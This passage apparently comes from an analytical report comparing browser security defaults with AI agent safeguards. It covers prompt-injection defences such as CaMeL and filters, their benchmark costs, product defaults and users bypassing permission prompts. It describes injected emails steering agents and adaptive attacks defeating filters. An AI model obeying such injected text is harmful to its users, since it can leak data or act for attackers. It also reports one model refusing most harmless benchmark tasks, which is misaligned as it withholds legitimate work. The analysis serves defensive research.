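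Mozilla gave up on making SameSite=Lax the default in 2024. Frederik Braun, a Mozilla engineer quoted in Willison (2024), said the default would break too many sites without Chrome's two-minute exemption, but many of the attacks would still work with the exemption. Mozilla preferred to put its effort into Total Cookie Protection, which gives each site a separate store of cookies. In baku's *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, a Mozilla engineer said there were no plans to try again in 2025, and the default was still off in Firefox 149 in 2026. Mozilla has since reopened its list of affected sites because having a different default from Chrome now breaks some sites in Firefox.

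Apple's attempt was shorter. Wolfe (2024), in *Update remaining tests to conform to new SameSite=Lax by default cookie behavior*, confirmed that the change was intentional in test versions of iOS 18. The same month, Chon (2024), in *iOS 18 does not allow a client application to specify SameSite=None*, reported that it broke logins in an organisation's own iPhone app. The app stored a login cookie on the phone, and Apple's software had no way for apps to label such a cookie `None`. Apple wrote a fix but released iOS 18 to the public without it, and other developers soon reported that their customers had the same problem. By 3 October, less than three weeks after the release, Apple had restored the old default in iOS 18.0.1.

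### HTTPS: warnings that grew as the obstacles shrank

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Without encryption, anyone who controls part of the network can read a page or alter it on the way. Helme's crawls measure how many of the million most popular sites redirect visitors from HTTP to HTTPS.

| Crawl | Sites redirecting to HTTPS | Sites added per year since previous crawl |
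|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 62,043 | |
| March 2020 | 528,498 | 102,000 |
| June 2022 | 589,979 | 27,000 |
| June 2026 | 658,038 | 17,000 |

The 2026 figure is 80% of the sites that responded. The 2025 Web Almanac found higher shares, with HTTPS used for 97.3% of mobile home pages and 98.8% of all mobile requests. Helme's method misses sites that support HTTPS but don't redirect people to it, and his list gives an obscure site the same weight as a famous one. Chrome's data, which counts the pages people visit, shows the same early surge. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the HTTPS share at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, with little progress since.

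HTTPS became cheaper and easier to set up during those five years. A site needs a certificate to use HTTPS, and in 2015 most certificates cost money and took some effort to install. That December, a non-profit called Let's Encrypt opened to the public, offering free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. By 2025 it supplied certificates to 52.6% of the sites in the Web Almanac. Browser makers also made HTTP less attractive. Chrome stopped letting HTTP pages ask for a user's location in 2016, and browsers made newer features, such as offline support, available only over HTTPS. They also supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol, only on encrypted connections. A site owner with no interest in security might therefore still want HTTPS.

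In January 2017, Chrome started labelling HTTP pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018, it extended the label to every HTTP page. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, say this label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the user's experience when so many sites still used HTTP.

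It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, because they overlapped with one another, with government rules that required HTTPS on official sites, and with the alarm that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. Free certificates were probably essential. Private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, offer a rough comparison, because certificates for them are still difficult to get. Thompson and colleagues found that 84% of page visits in Chrome on Linux used HTTPS, or nearly 97% when they excluded private addresses. Certificates may not explain the whole difference, since an attacker has to be on the same network to target a private site, and the people who run these sites may therefore care less about HTTPS. Still, HTTP remained far more common where certificates were hard to get, even though the browser and its warnings were the same.

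Labels protected users only partly. DeBlasio and colleagues point out that users often overlook them, and that a label appears only after the connection has already exposed the user's data. Some HTTP addresses also redirect to HTTPS so quickly that the browser never displays the label, even though an attacker could intercept the first request. In 2022 Chrome added an optional setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", which asks the user before opening a page over HTTP. Google then tested turning it on by default for a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

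Chrome's design partly explains the low numbers. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for an insecure site the user visits regularly, and the default version doesn't warn about private addresses. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic, many of which only needed to fix a redirect that nobody had noticed. It announced the change a year ahead, in October 2025. It planned to turn the setting on in April 2026 for more than a billion users who had chosen stronger protection, and had turned it on for everyone by 21 October. Users can still turn it off.

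The strict default came about eleven years after the surge began and four years after the optional version, when it would interrupt very few people. This is a discouraging precedent for agents if the restriction has to wait until hardly anyone needs the ability. But Google can act much faster when the repair is simple. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that sites had until 15 March 2027, a little over three months, to replace certificates that depend on an older type of cryptographic key. The change is part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Site owners only have to obtain a new certificate, and visitors to a site that misses the deadline will get a full-page warning.

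### Third-party cookies: the default that Google couldn't change

A third-party cookie belongs to a site other than the one in the address bar. If a newspaper and a shoe shop both include code from the same advertising company, the company can use its cookie to recognise the same browser on both sites and show the newspaper's reader the shoes they looked at yesterday. Some embedded logins, payment forms and customer-service chats also depend on these cookies.

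Safari limited third-party cookies from its early days and introduced much stricter rules against tracking in 2017. It blocked third-party cookies entirely by default in March 2020, ten days before Google withdrew the much milder SameSite rule. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019 and made Total Cookie Protection the default in 2022. Under that system, an embedded chat service can still recognize a returning visitor on one shop's site, but it gets a different cookie on the next shop's site and can't link the two visits. Both browsers also let an embedded service request wider access when it has a good reason.

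Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome would remove third-party cookies within two years. In 2021 it delayed the removal to late 2023, and in 2022 it delayed it again, to late 2024. In January 2024 it blocked the cookies for 1% of Chrome users, about 30 million people. That July it dropped the plan to remove them and proposed a new screen where users would choose, and in April 2025 it dropped the screen too. Users can block third-party cookies in Chrome's settings, but the default didn't change.

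Google's technical preparation was at least as careful as for SameSite. Sites had already labelled their cross-site cookies for the SameSite change, so Chrome could use those labels to identify them. Google also ran a deprecation trial, in which a site registers for a token that temporarily restores the old behaviour for its visitors. The site's owner gets time to adapt, and the browser maker learns which sites still depend on the feature. Google excluded advertising services from the trial because the change was meant to remove cross-site tracking.

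Blocking third-party cookies also threatened advertising revenue. In a 2019 experiment, Google disabled them for a random share of visitors to 500 large publishers, and advertising revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. The same year, academic economists Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti used data from one large American media company to estimate that a cookie raised revenue by only about 4%. Google's figure probably overstates the loss if everyone's cookies were disabled, because advertisers in the experiment could move their spending to visitors who still had them. But publishers had to plan without knowing which estimate was closer, and those that believed Google's had a strong reason to resist.

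Google tried to develop replacements for cookies under the name Privacy Sandbox. In one, the browser worked out a user's broad interests and shared a few with advertisers, without revealing which sites the user had visited. Advertising companies complained that the replacements were less useful than cookies and would leave them dependent on Google.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into Google's plan to remove the cookies in January 2021. Google makes the most popular browser and runs one of the largest advertising businesses. After its rivals lost the cookies, it would still have known a great deal about people from its search engine and YouTube. In February 2022 the regulator accepted legally binding promises from Google, including one not to remove the cookies until it had dealt with the competition concerns. A change that was good for privacy could therefore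 be illegal for Google in particular. When Google postponed the removal for the third time, in April 2024, it cited disagreements within the industry and the regulator's need for time to review test results. In October 2025 Google retired most of the replacement technologies, and the regulator released it from its promises.

It is hard to tell whether Google would have gone ahead without the regulator. The delays also suited its advertising business, which sold ads that relied on the same cookies. Google's stated reasons are consistent with either being prevented from acting or losing interest.

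### Why the outcomes differed

`Lax` by default lasted in Chrome but failed in Firefox and Safari, and the opposite happened with limits on third-party cookies. The amount of breakage can't explain both results, because blocking third-party cookies altogether is stricter than `Lax` by default, which only affects cookies that a site has left unlabelled.

Chrome's size probably explains much of the SameSite result. Chrome has roughly two-thirds of the world's browser use, so a site that breaks in Chrome loses most of its visitors, and its owner has to fix it quickly. If a site breaks only in Firefox, its owner can tell visitors to use another browser. Google's large groups of test users and slow rollout also helped, though Mozilla failed despite the advantage of going second.

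Google's size was a disadvantage when it came to third-party cookies, because it was the reason the regulator became involved. Neither Apple nor Mozilla ran a large business selling advertisements across other companies' websites, so they could impose losses on advertisers without giving up much revenue or giving an obvious advantage to an advertising business of their own.

The changes that lasted in Chrome also left sites an easy way to keep working. A site could get a free certificate or add a few words to a cookie. Apple's failure with iOS 18 is the best evidence that an easy fix matters, since developers had no way to request the old behaviour for the apps that broke. Advertisers had no similar fix for the loss of third-party cookies, because Google meant to remove their ability to track people across sites.

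Restrictions on agents also differ in whether they allow narrow exceptions. If a vendor blocks outbound connections by default but lets a user reopen them for one named service, that exception is similar to `SameSite=None`. If the vendor removes live browsing, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does, a user who needs today's web pages has to turn off the protection entirely.

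## How much do safeguards cost an AI agent in completed work?

Safeguards can reduce an agent's completed work modestly or to nothing, depending mainly on whether the agent can plan a task before it reads anything an attacker could have written. In one 2026 test, CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that fixes the plan in advance, lowered task completion by about 13 percentage points for the two strongest models. In another test, where every task required the agent to change its plan partway through, agents using CaMeL completed no tasks. Researchers usually report "benign utility", the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it, alongside the attack success rate, because an agent that does nothing would also resist every attack.

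### What each kind of safeguard takes away

Filters check the text a tool returns before the agent reads it. PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector are small models trained to recognise injected instructions, while PromptArmor uses a large language model to find the suspicious passage and remove it. An agent completes less work when a filter mistakes useful text for an attack. For example, an instruction on a checkout page to log in first comes from an outsider, but the agent has to follow it to finish the purchase.

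In a tool restriction called Tool Filter, a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the task seems to need, and the agent works without the rest. An agent summarising a document then can't send email, even if the document contains instructions to do so. But the agent gets stuck if the task needs a tool the model didn't pick.

Runtime policies check each tool call as the agent works. In Progent, a model usually writes the list of permitted calls from the user's request and updates it along the way. DRIFT starts with a planned sequence of calls and a checklist for their contents, and a model then judges whether any departure from the plan still serves the user. CaMeL is stricter than both because it allows no departures from the plan.

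### One task through CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the caterer's address in Priya's last email and ask the caterer to confirm lunch for 20. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, walks through a similar request. CaMeL would turn this one into a short program:

```
email = last_email(sender="Priya")
address = quarantined_model("Find the caterer's address", email)
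send_email(to=address, body="Please confirm lunch for 20.")
```

1. A planning model writes the program after seeing only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. Hidden text could trick it into returning an attacker's address, but it has no tools, so it can't send anything.
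4. The interpreter records that the address came from an email and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that mail may go only to recipients the user trusts. If the caterer isn't one of them, it asks the user.

Willison welcomed this protection because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But someone has to write and maintain rules like the one in step 5, and he was nervous about any design that makes users think about security policies. Frequent questions could also cause approval fatigue.

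Suppose the user says, "Do whatever Priya asks in her last email," and Priya wants the agent to book a room and invite three people. The planning model can't write those steps because it isn't allowed to read the email. If it could, an attacker could also write the plan by sending an email. CaMeL therefore has to stop, although Priya's request is harmless and an ordinary agent would carry it out.

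CaMeL can handle a choice that the user foresees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program can contain branches and untrusted data can decide which one runs. For example, the user could ask the agent to book the room if Priya confirms the date and to do nothing otherwise. Her email could then select either option but couldn't add a third. Most failures in the paper's tests happened because the program was fixed before the agent had seen the data, and the need for another step became clear only later.

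Many other designs have the same limit. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 defences published by October 2025 and judged that 34 couldn't handle tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads, although a few of the 34 could with a person's help. For now, designs that let untrusted text lead to an important action usually ask the user to approve that action. Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers can then target the user's judgement, and they say the deepest open problem in the area is which such tasks can be made secure.

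### Predictable tasks and open-ended ones

The most widely used test of these defences is AgentDojo, which gives agents 97 ordinary tasks in simulated bank accounts, inboxes, chat channels and travel sites. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's original result on this test as near-zero attack success with utility still high. But it also finds that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts, so AgentDojo hardly tests CaMeL's main weakness.

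The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take about seven steps each, compared with three or four in AgentDojo.

| Safeguard | Benign utility, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Benign utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
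| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60.0% | 27.2% | 58.3% | 14.5% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On GPT-4o, the agent completed 30% of tasks or fewer with every safeguard in the table that kept attack success below 5%. Progent and DRIFT did poorly even though Wang and colleagues count them among the seven defences that can handle this kind of task. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. PromptGuard 2 does not appear to reduce task completion in the table, but it discards the whole tool result when it detects an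 attack. Under attack, GPT-4o with PromptGuard 2 completed only 20.8% of its tasks.

Li and colleagues chose these older models partly because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attacks, and they report that the defences also struggled on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark contains only tasks that CaMeL's design rules out, which helps explain its zero. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so the figures measure work done without human help.

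The share of tasks that need replanning is 6% in AgentDojo and 100% in AgentDyn, and real workloads fall somewhere in between. If 30% of a user's tasks needed it, CaMeL would fail roughly those 30%, plus any it failed among the rest. None of these studies measured the share for real users, which may be the most useful missing number for predicting adoption. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, expect typical requests to be loosely specified, because people leave the details to the agent.

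Open-ended requests are also the most vulnerable to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user let outside content decide. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, standard attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified everything, and 87.5% when the user let the content decide what to do. A vendor therefore can't avoid the trade-off by exempting open-ended tasks from its safeguards.

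Strict defences also reduced the work agents completed on AgentDojo's more predictable tasks. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found the largest losses with the defences that appeared to protect best. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut benign utility by a quarter to a half on every model. DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent lowered it by at most 7. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Defences that greatly reduced utility could still fail. PIGuard stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but attacks adapted to the agent and its defence succeeded 28.0% of the time.

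### Combining safeguards

Security specialists often recommend several layers of defence because one layer may catch what another misses. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences alone and in combination, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and AgentDojo. The undefended agent completed 80.0% of ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 13.3% of the time. With Tool Filter and a defence that marks the boundaries of outside text, the agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time. It also used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent.

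A stack of four defences stopped every standard attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 tasks (5.0%). The stack marked untrusted text, cleaned it twice and checked each tool call against the user's task. When the researchers designed attacks for each combination, the stack gave no more protection than the pair of defences, and attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against both.

The researchers found that 30 of the stack's 38 failures appeared only when its defences interacted. A similar failure occurred in another combination, where one defence added its marker for untrusted text to a file's ID number and the agent then asked for a file that didn't exist. When the researchers changed the four-part stack to record where each piece of cleaned text came from, utility rose from 5.0% to 35.0%, still with no successful attacks.

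Vendors can therefore recover some of the work lost to layering through better engineering. Chen and colleagues turned their repairs into rules for a coding agent, which used them to repair six stacks it hadn't seen. The repaired stacks completed every ordinary task in the test, compared with 85.4% when the agent made repairs without the rules.

The pair lowered task completion by 15 points on two other models, compared with 2.5 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its success also may not carry over to harder work, because it relies on Tool Filter, which left GPT-4o completing only 8.3% of AgentDyn's tasks.

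### Why estimates for the same design differ

Published figures for how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Its developers reported that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a loss of 7 points. The later tests in the table below found losses of 13 to 53 points. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), one of the larger studies, tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer.

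| Test | Models | No defence | With CaMeL | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0.0% | 53.3 |
| AgentDojo (Chen and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 30.0% | 50.0 |
| AgentDojo (Xu and colleagues) | 15 open-weight models | 59.4% | 24.9% | 34.5 |
| AssetOpsBench (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Five models | | | 21.6 |
| AssetOpsBench (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | | | 13.4 |

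The loss in completed work depends heavily on the choice of tasks, as AgentDyn shows, and on the model. CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program without seeing the data. In 68% of attempts with IBM's Granite 4.2-8B, it had no program that would run. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of such failures fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger.

Researchers also configure CaMeL differently. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who used a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, wrote a full description of what each tool returns, because the planning model has to know the format in advance. They also left out CaMeL's rules about where data may go, such as the trusted-recipient rule in the catering example. Because those rules can block tasks, their figures probably understate how many tasks the complete design would leave unfinished. Xu and colleagues kept the rules that CaMeL's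 developers had written.

Studies also differ in what they count. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written. In their separate test based on AgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks when nobody was attacking it, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks. They therefore reported its utility both with and without the refusals. *ActGuard* (2026) counts 629 attack cases in AgentDojo, whereas Xu and colleagues count 949. In a test with 40 runs, one task changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues doubled their number of runs, the utility of their successful pair fell from 77.5% to 70.0%.

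Some reported performance losses are mistakes. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) studied defences for an agent's long-term memory and corrected an earlier estimate that one of them lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The defended agent had been running on a different model, which accounted for 2.9 of those points. In the corrected study, none of the four defences had a detectable effect on accuracy in ordinary conversation, and using all four together increased token use by 4.5%. The conversations didn't require the agent to take any actions, so the result doesn't show that restrictions on actions would have as little effect.

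Estimates of computing use have similar problems. Chen and colleagues found that CaMeL used nearly five times as many tokens as an undefended agent, well above its developers' figure. Speed can also be misleading. In a test by Wang and colleagues, Progent took about a fifth less time than the undefended agent because it often gave up early. Task Shield, which uses another model to check each tool call, took three times as long.

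### Which costs are falling

The clearest improvement in safeguards is that they need less computing. CapLite, a design by Xu and colleagues, used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL, and completed slightly more ordinary tasks (28.1% against 24.9%). None of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded. CapLite saves tokens by making its security decisions with ordinary code. Before reading any outside data, it commits to the actions that will change something, such as sending a message or making a payment. It can still choose what to read as it goes, but it allows these actions only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other sensitive detail.

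Under that last condition, a user who asks CapLite to pay the bill in a file, without naming the payee or the amount, has to confirm both. The undefended agents completed 59.4% of tasks, about twice as many as CapLite did. Much of the gap came from small models leaving necessary steps out of their plans, which larger models might do less often.

Better models seem to reduce the loss. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 lost 13.4 points with CaMeL, compared with an average of 21.6 across all five models in the same test, some of which were much weaker. This is a comparison between models rather than a trend over time, but it suggests that the loss from planning in advance will shrink as vendors upgrade their models, although even a better model can't plan for an instruction it isn't allowed to read.

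Newer designs try to avoid that problem by letting the plan change. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), separate worker agents read outside data and pass back only the values needed, in a fixed format. The agent completed 64.4% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence, and attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time. ROPE, which Ma and colleagues tested, lets the agent replan but checks whether the sensitive details of each action can be traced back to the user. On AgentDyn, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility only from 46.7% to 43.3%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 36.7% to 25.0%. Attack success stayed below 3% on both models. These are the most encouraging results for open-ended work, but AGENTSYS was tested by its own designers, and some of ROPE's designers helped test it.

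Filters are improving as well. In a November 2026 test, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time against both PromptArmor and an older type of filter, but utility was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with the older filter. CaMeL cut attack success to 2.5%, with utility of 27.5%. On those figures, a vendor that chose CaMeL over PromptArmor would give up most of the agent's work to lower attack success by five percentage points.

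The loss of completed work is therefore shrinking fastest for predictable tasks, where strict safeguards were already most practical. A company could probably restrict an agent that pays approved suppliers without losing much, as CNN could have adopted a strict CSP because its pages loaded a fairly stable set of scripts. A general assistant that follows instructions in emails and web pages is more like the BBC's site, whose adverts kept changing what the policy had to allow.

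Stronger models also make the benefit harder to see. Without CaMeL, attacks in the AgentDojo-based test by Peters-Gill and colleagues succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work. But a customer who compared GPT-5.5 agents with and without CaMeL on that test would see the one with CaMeL complete fewer tasks and stop no additional attacks.

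## Which safeguards do agent products ship, and do users leave them on?

Most agent products offer some way to restrict the agent, but many users loosen the restrictions or turn them off. The best figures come from Anthropic's Claude Code, where by mid-2026, 62% of users had either bypassed the permission prompts or told it to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A sandbox interrupts users less often than permission prompts do, so they have less reason to turn it off, but vendors don't seem to have published how many users disable it.

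### What 21 products offered in April 2026

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 widely used agents for programming, operating computers and business work, and counted how many offered each of five kinds of safeguard.

| Kind of safeguard | Example | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | A list of folders or tools the agent may use | 16 |
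| Permission prompts | A request to approve a shell command | 15 |
| Written policies | A file of rules about what the agent may do | 14 |
| Trust labels | A mark on outside data that limits what the agent can do with it | 0 |
| Automatic intent checks | A comparison of each action with the user's request | 0 |

A product counted if public documents, such as manuals and engineering blogs, described at least one safeguard of that kind. A short list of blocked commands therefore counted as much as an isolated virtual machine. The survey shows only what the products offered, and it would have missed any safeguards vendors kept private.

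Some of the written policies are not enforced. Claude Code users can write rules in CLAUDE.md, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has similar files. The software adds the rules to the model's context and relies on the model to follow them. Wang and colleagues call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because a prompt injection can contradict the rules. They found that a developer or administrator usually has to write the more reliable kinds of policy, so ordinary users tend to get the weakest kind.

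None of the 21 products in the survey used trust labels, the category that includes CaMeL's approach. The survey also found none with intent checks, but that finding is already out of date. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that OpenAI released in late April for Codex, its programming agent. When Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox, a second model approves or denies the request, taking into account what the user asked for. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on individual and Team plans in August, makes a similar check.

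Wang and colleagues took the zero as a sign that vendors had learned from experience to rely on people. That now looks doubtful, because within months of the survey two of the largest vendors began letting a model decide many routine approvals.

### Missing sandboxes and open tool servers

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 agents up to the end of 2025. Nine had documented sandboxes or virtual machines, seven had documented defences against prompt injection, and nine had no documented guardrails. Of the 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents, seven had documented guardrails that customers could set up but no documented sandboxing.

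These figures are lower than the survey's partly because a sandbox is only one kind of scope limit. The Index also covers an earlier period and leaves out agents that can only write code, which are more likely to have a sandbox. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, and they found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, so some of those products may have safeguards that their makers never described. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

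An agent's security also depends on choices made by the people who run its tools. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Whoever runs an MCP server decides whether an agent has to prove it has permission to use the server's tools, much as a website's owner decides whether to send a CSP.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without a password or key, 30% used OAuth, which lets users log in and grant limited access to their accounts, and 29% used fixed keys. Most of the open servers the researchers examined seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one that a company had meant for internal use exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

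Having a login system did not guarantee protection. Zhou and colleagues could test 119 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, and all 119 had at least one flaw. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a separate scan in July 2026, recorded 380 authentication deficiencies across 414 servers, although some servers may have had several. Some operators may have built their servers before the MCP standard offered much guidance, because it did not require authentication when it launched in November 2024 and its designers added OAuth the following March.

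### Defaults in programming and browser agents

Codex has one of the strictest defaults among programming agents. According to OpenAI's documentation, it has no network access unless the user enables it, and it can change files only in the current project. It asks for approval before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker takes control of the model. A user can remove them by choosing the `danger-full-access` setting and turning off approvals.

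Other products have very different default safeguards. The OpenCode row in the table below comes from *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compared the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming. Most of the other rows come from Wang and colleagues.

| Product | Default | How users can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | No network access, and changes only inside the project | Allow rules or Full Access mode |
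| Gemini CLI | Restricted mode, which asks before acting | Approve wider permissions |
| Copilot CLI | Works only in folders the user has trusted | Approve a whole session or skip all approvals |
| Cursor | Edits files freely but asks about shell commands | Auto-Run mode |
| Claude Code | An automatic check on most plans since August 2026, and permission prompts before that | Allow rules or bypass mode |
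| OpenCode | Allows everything inside the project | Already open |
| Aider | No sandbox | Already open |

OpenCode, which has more GitHub stars than any other dedicated programming agent in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, has no isolation enforced by the operating system. Mini-SWE-Agent, a program of about 100 lines that researchers use as a baseline, limits only the cost and number of steps. Some developers probably run such tools inside their own containers, which a study of the product wouldn't detect. But a developer who installs either tool and does nothing else has much less protection than a new Codex user.

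Browser agents can't book a table or fill in a form without live web access, so they need a different kind of restriction. Staufer and colleagues found that four browser agents asked for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 agents had a "watch mode", which lets the user follow important actions as they happen. Perplexity's Comet browser worked without approval gates once the user had given it a task, and the researchers found no documented sandbox for it. These findings describe products at the end of 2025, so some details may have changed.

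Defaults can also depend on how an agent starts. HubSpot's agent builder for businesses requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without approval. There may be nobody present to respond to a prompt, so requiring approval would often delay the work.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is the clearest example of a product giving up features for safety. It removes live browsing, agent mode and deep research, and limits images. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse and blocks network access for code written in its Canvas editor. Search results may be old or missing. Personal accounts also lose live connections to outside services and many actions in connected apps, including the shopping agent. Users can still upload files and generate images.

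OpenAI introduced the mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, where administrators decide which members it applies to. It said the mode was meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. On 4 June it began offering the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. In June, OpenAI also suggested using the mode at times when someone is willing to lose features for more protection.

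Someone who needs a feature that Lockdown Mode blocks can turn the mode off for a single chat. This is easier than changing the account's settings and leaves other chats protected, but it unblocks everything in that chat, even if the user needs only one feature. Administrators can be more selective by choosing which apps and actions remain available, though OpenAI warns that the apps they allow can still leak data. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so turning it on in ChatGPT gives no extra protection there.

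OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people have turned Lockdown Mode on. The number is probably small, because users have to find the mode under advanced security settings, OpenAI tells most of them that they don't need it, and it removes some features people pay for. The mode has been available to personal accounts for half a year, which is good evidence that a vendor can offer a strict safeguard to a mass market but almost no evidence about how many users want one.

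For most users, OpenAI relies on warnings instead. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain network features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser, and lets users decide whether to use them. It plans to remove each label when its protections have improved enough. Chrome took a similar approach when it labelled HTTP pages "Not secure" but still opened them without asking.

### What people did with permission prompts

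Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier account of how it built auto mode. But Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, so they evidently read some of what the agent asks them to approve. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it describes something they care about, whereas a permission prompt might interrupt the work over one of dozens of similar commands.

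The comparison doesn't show how many dangerous commands people miss, since a user might reject a plan only because it's a poor way to write the program. Anthropic tested this more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, then put a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

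The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the result as part of its case for replacing prompts. But the testers had just as little to lose at the start of a session, so low stakes can't easily explain why they became less careful later. Fatigue is a more likely explanation.

According to Anthropic's figures, 62% of users had at some point avoided prompts by using bypass mode or clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command. That includes people who did so only once, for a harmless command. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Frequent users count more heavily in that figure, so those sessions could come from much less than a quarter of users.

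Experience seems to make people less cautious. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust", which may be partly right, since months of safe work are a reason to trust an agent. But most users will never have faced a prompt injection, so they have little evidence of how the agent would behave during one. Some of the difference may also come from people who dislike interruptions, turn the prompts off and then become heavy users.

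### Rules that allow almost anything

Users can also keep the prompts on and write rules that make them nearly useless. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A typical rule looks like this:

```
Bash(python:*)
```

An approval rule can let the agent run any command that starts with `python` without asking the user. The user may only have wanted to stop approving the same test script, but a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data to another computer. An attacker who controls the agent can have it write and run such a program without the user's approval.

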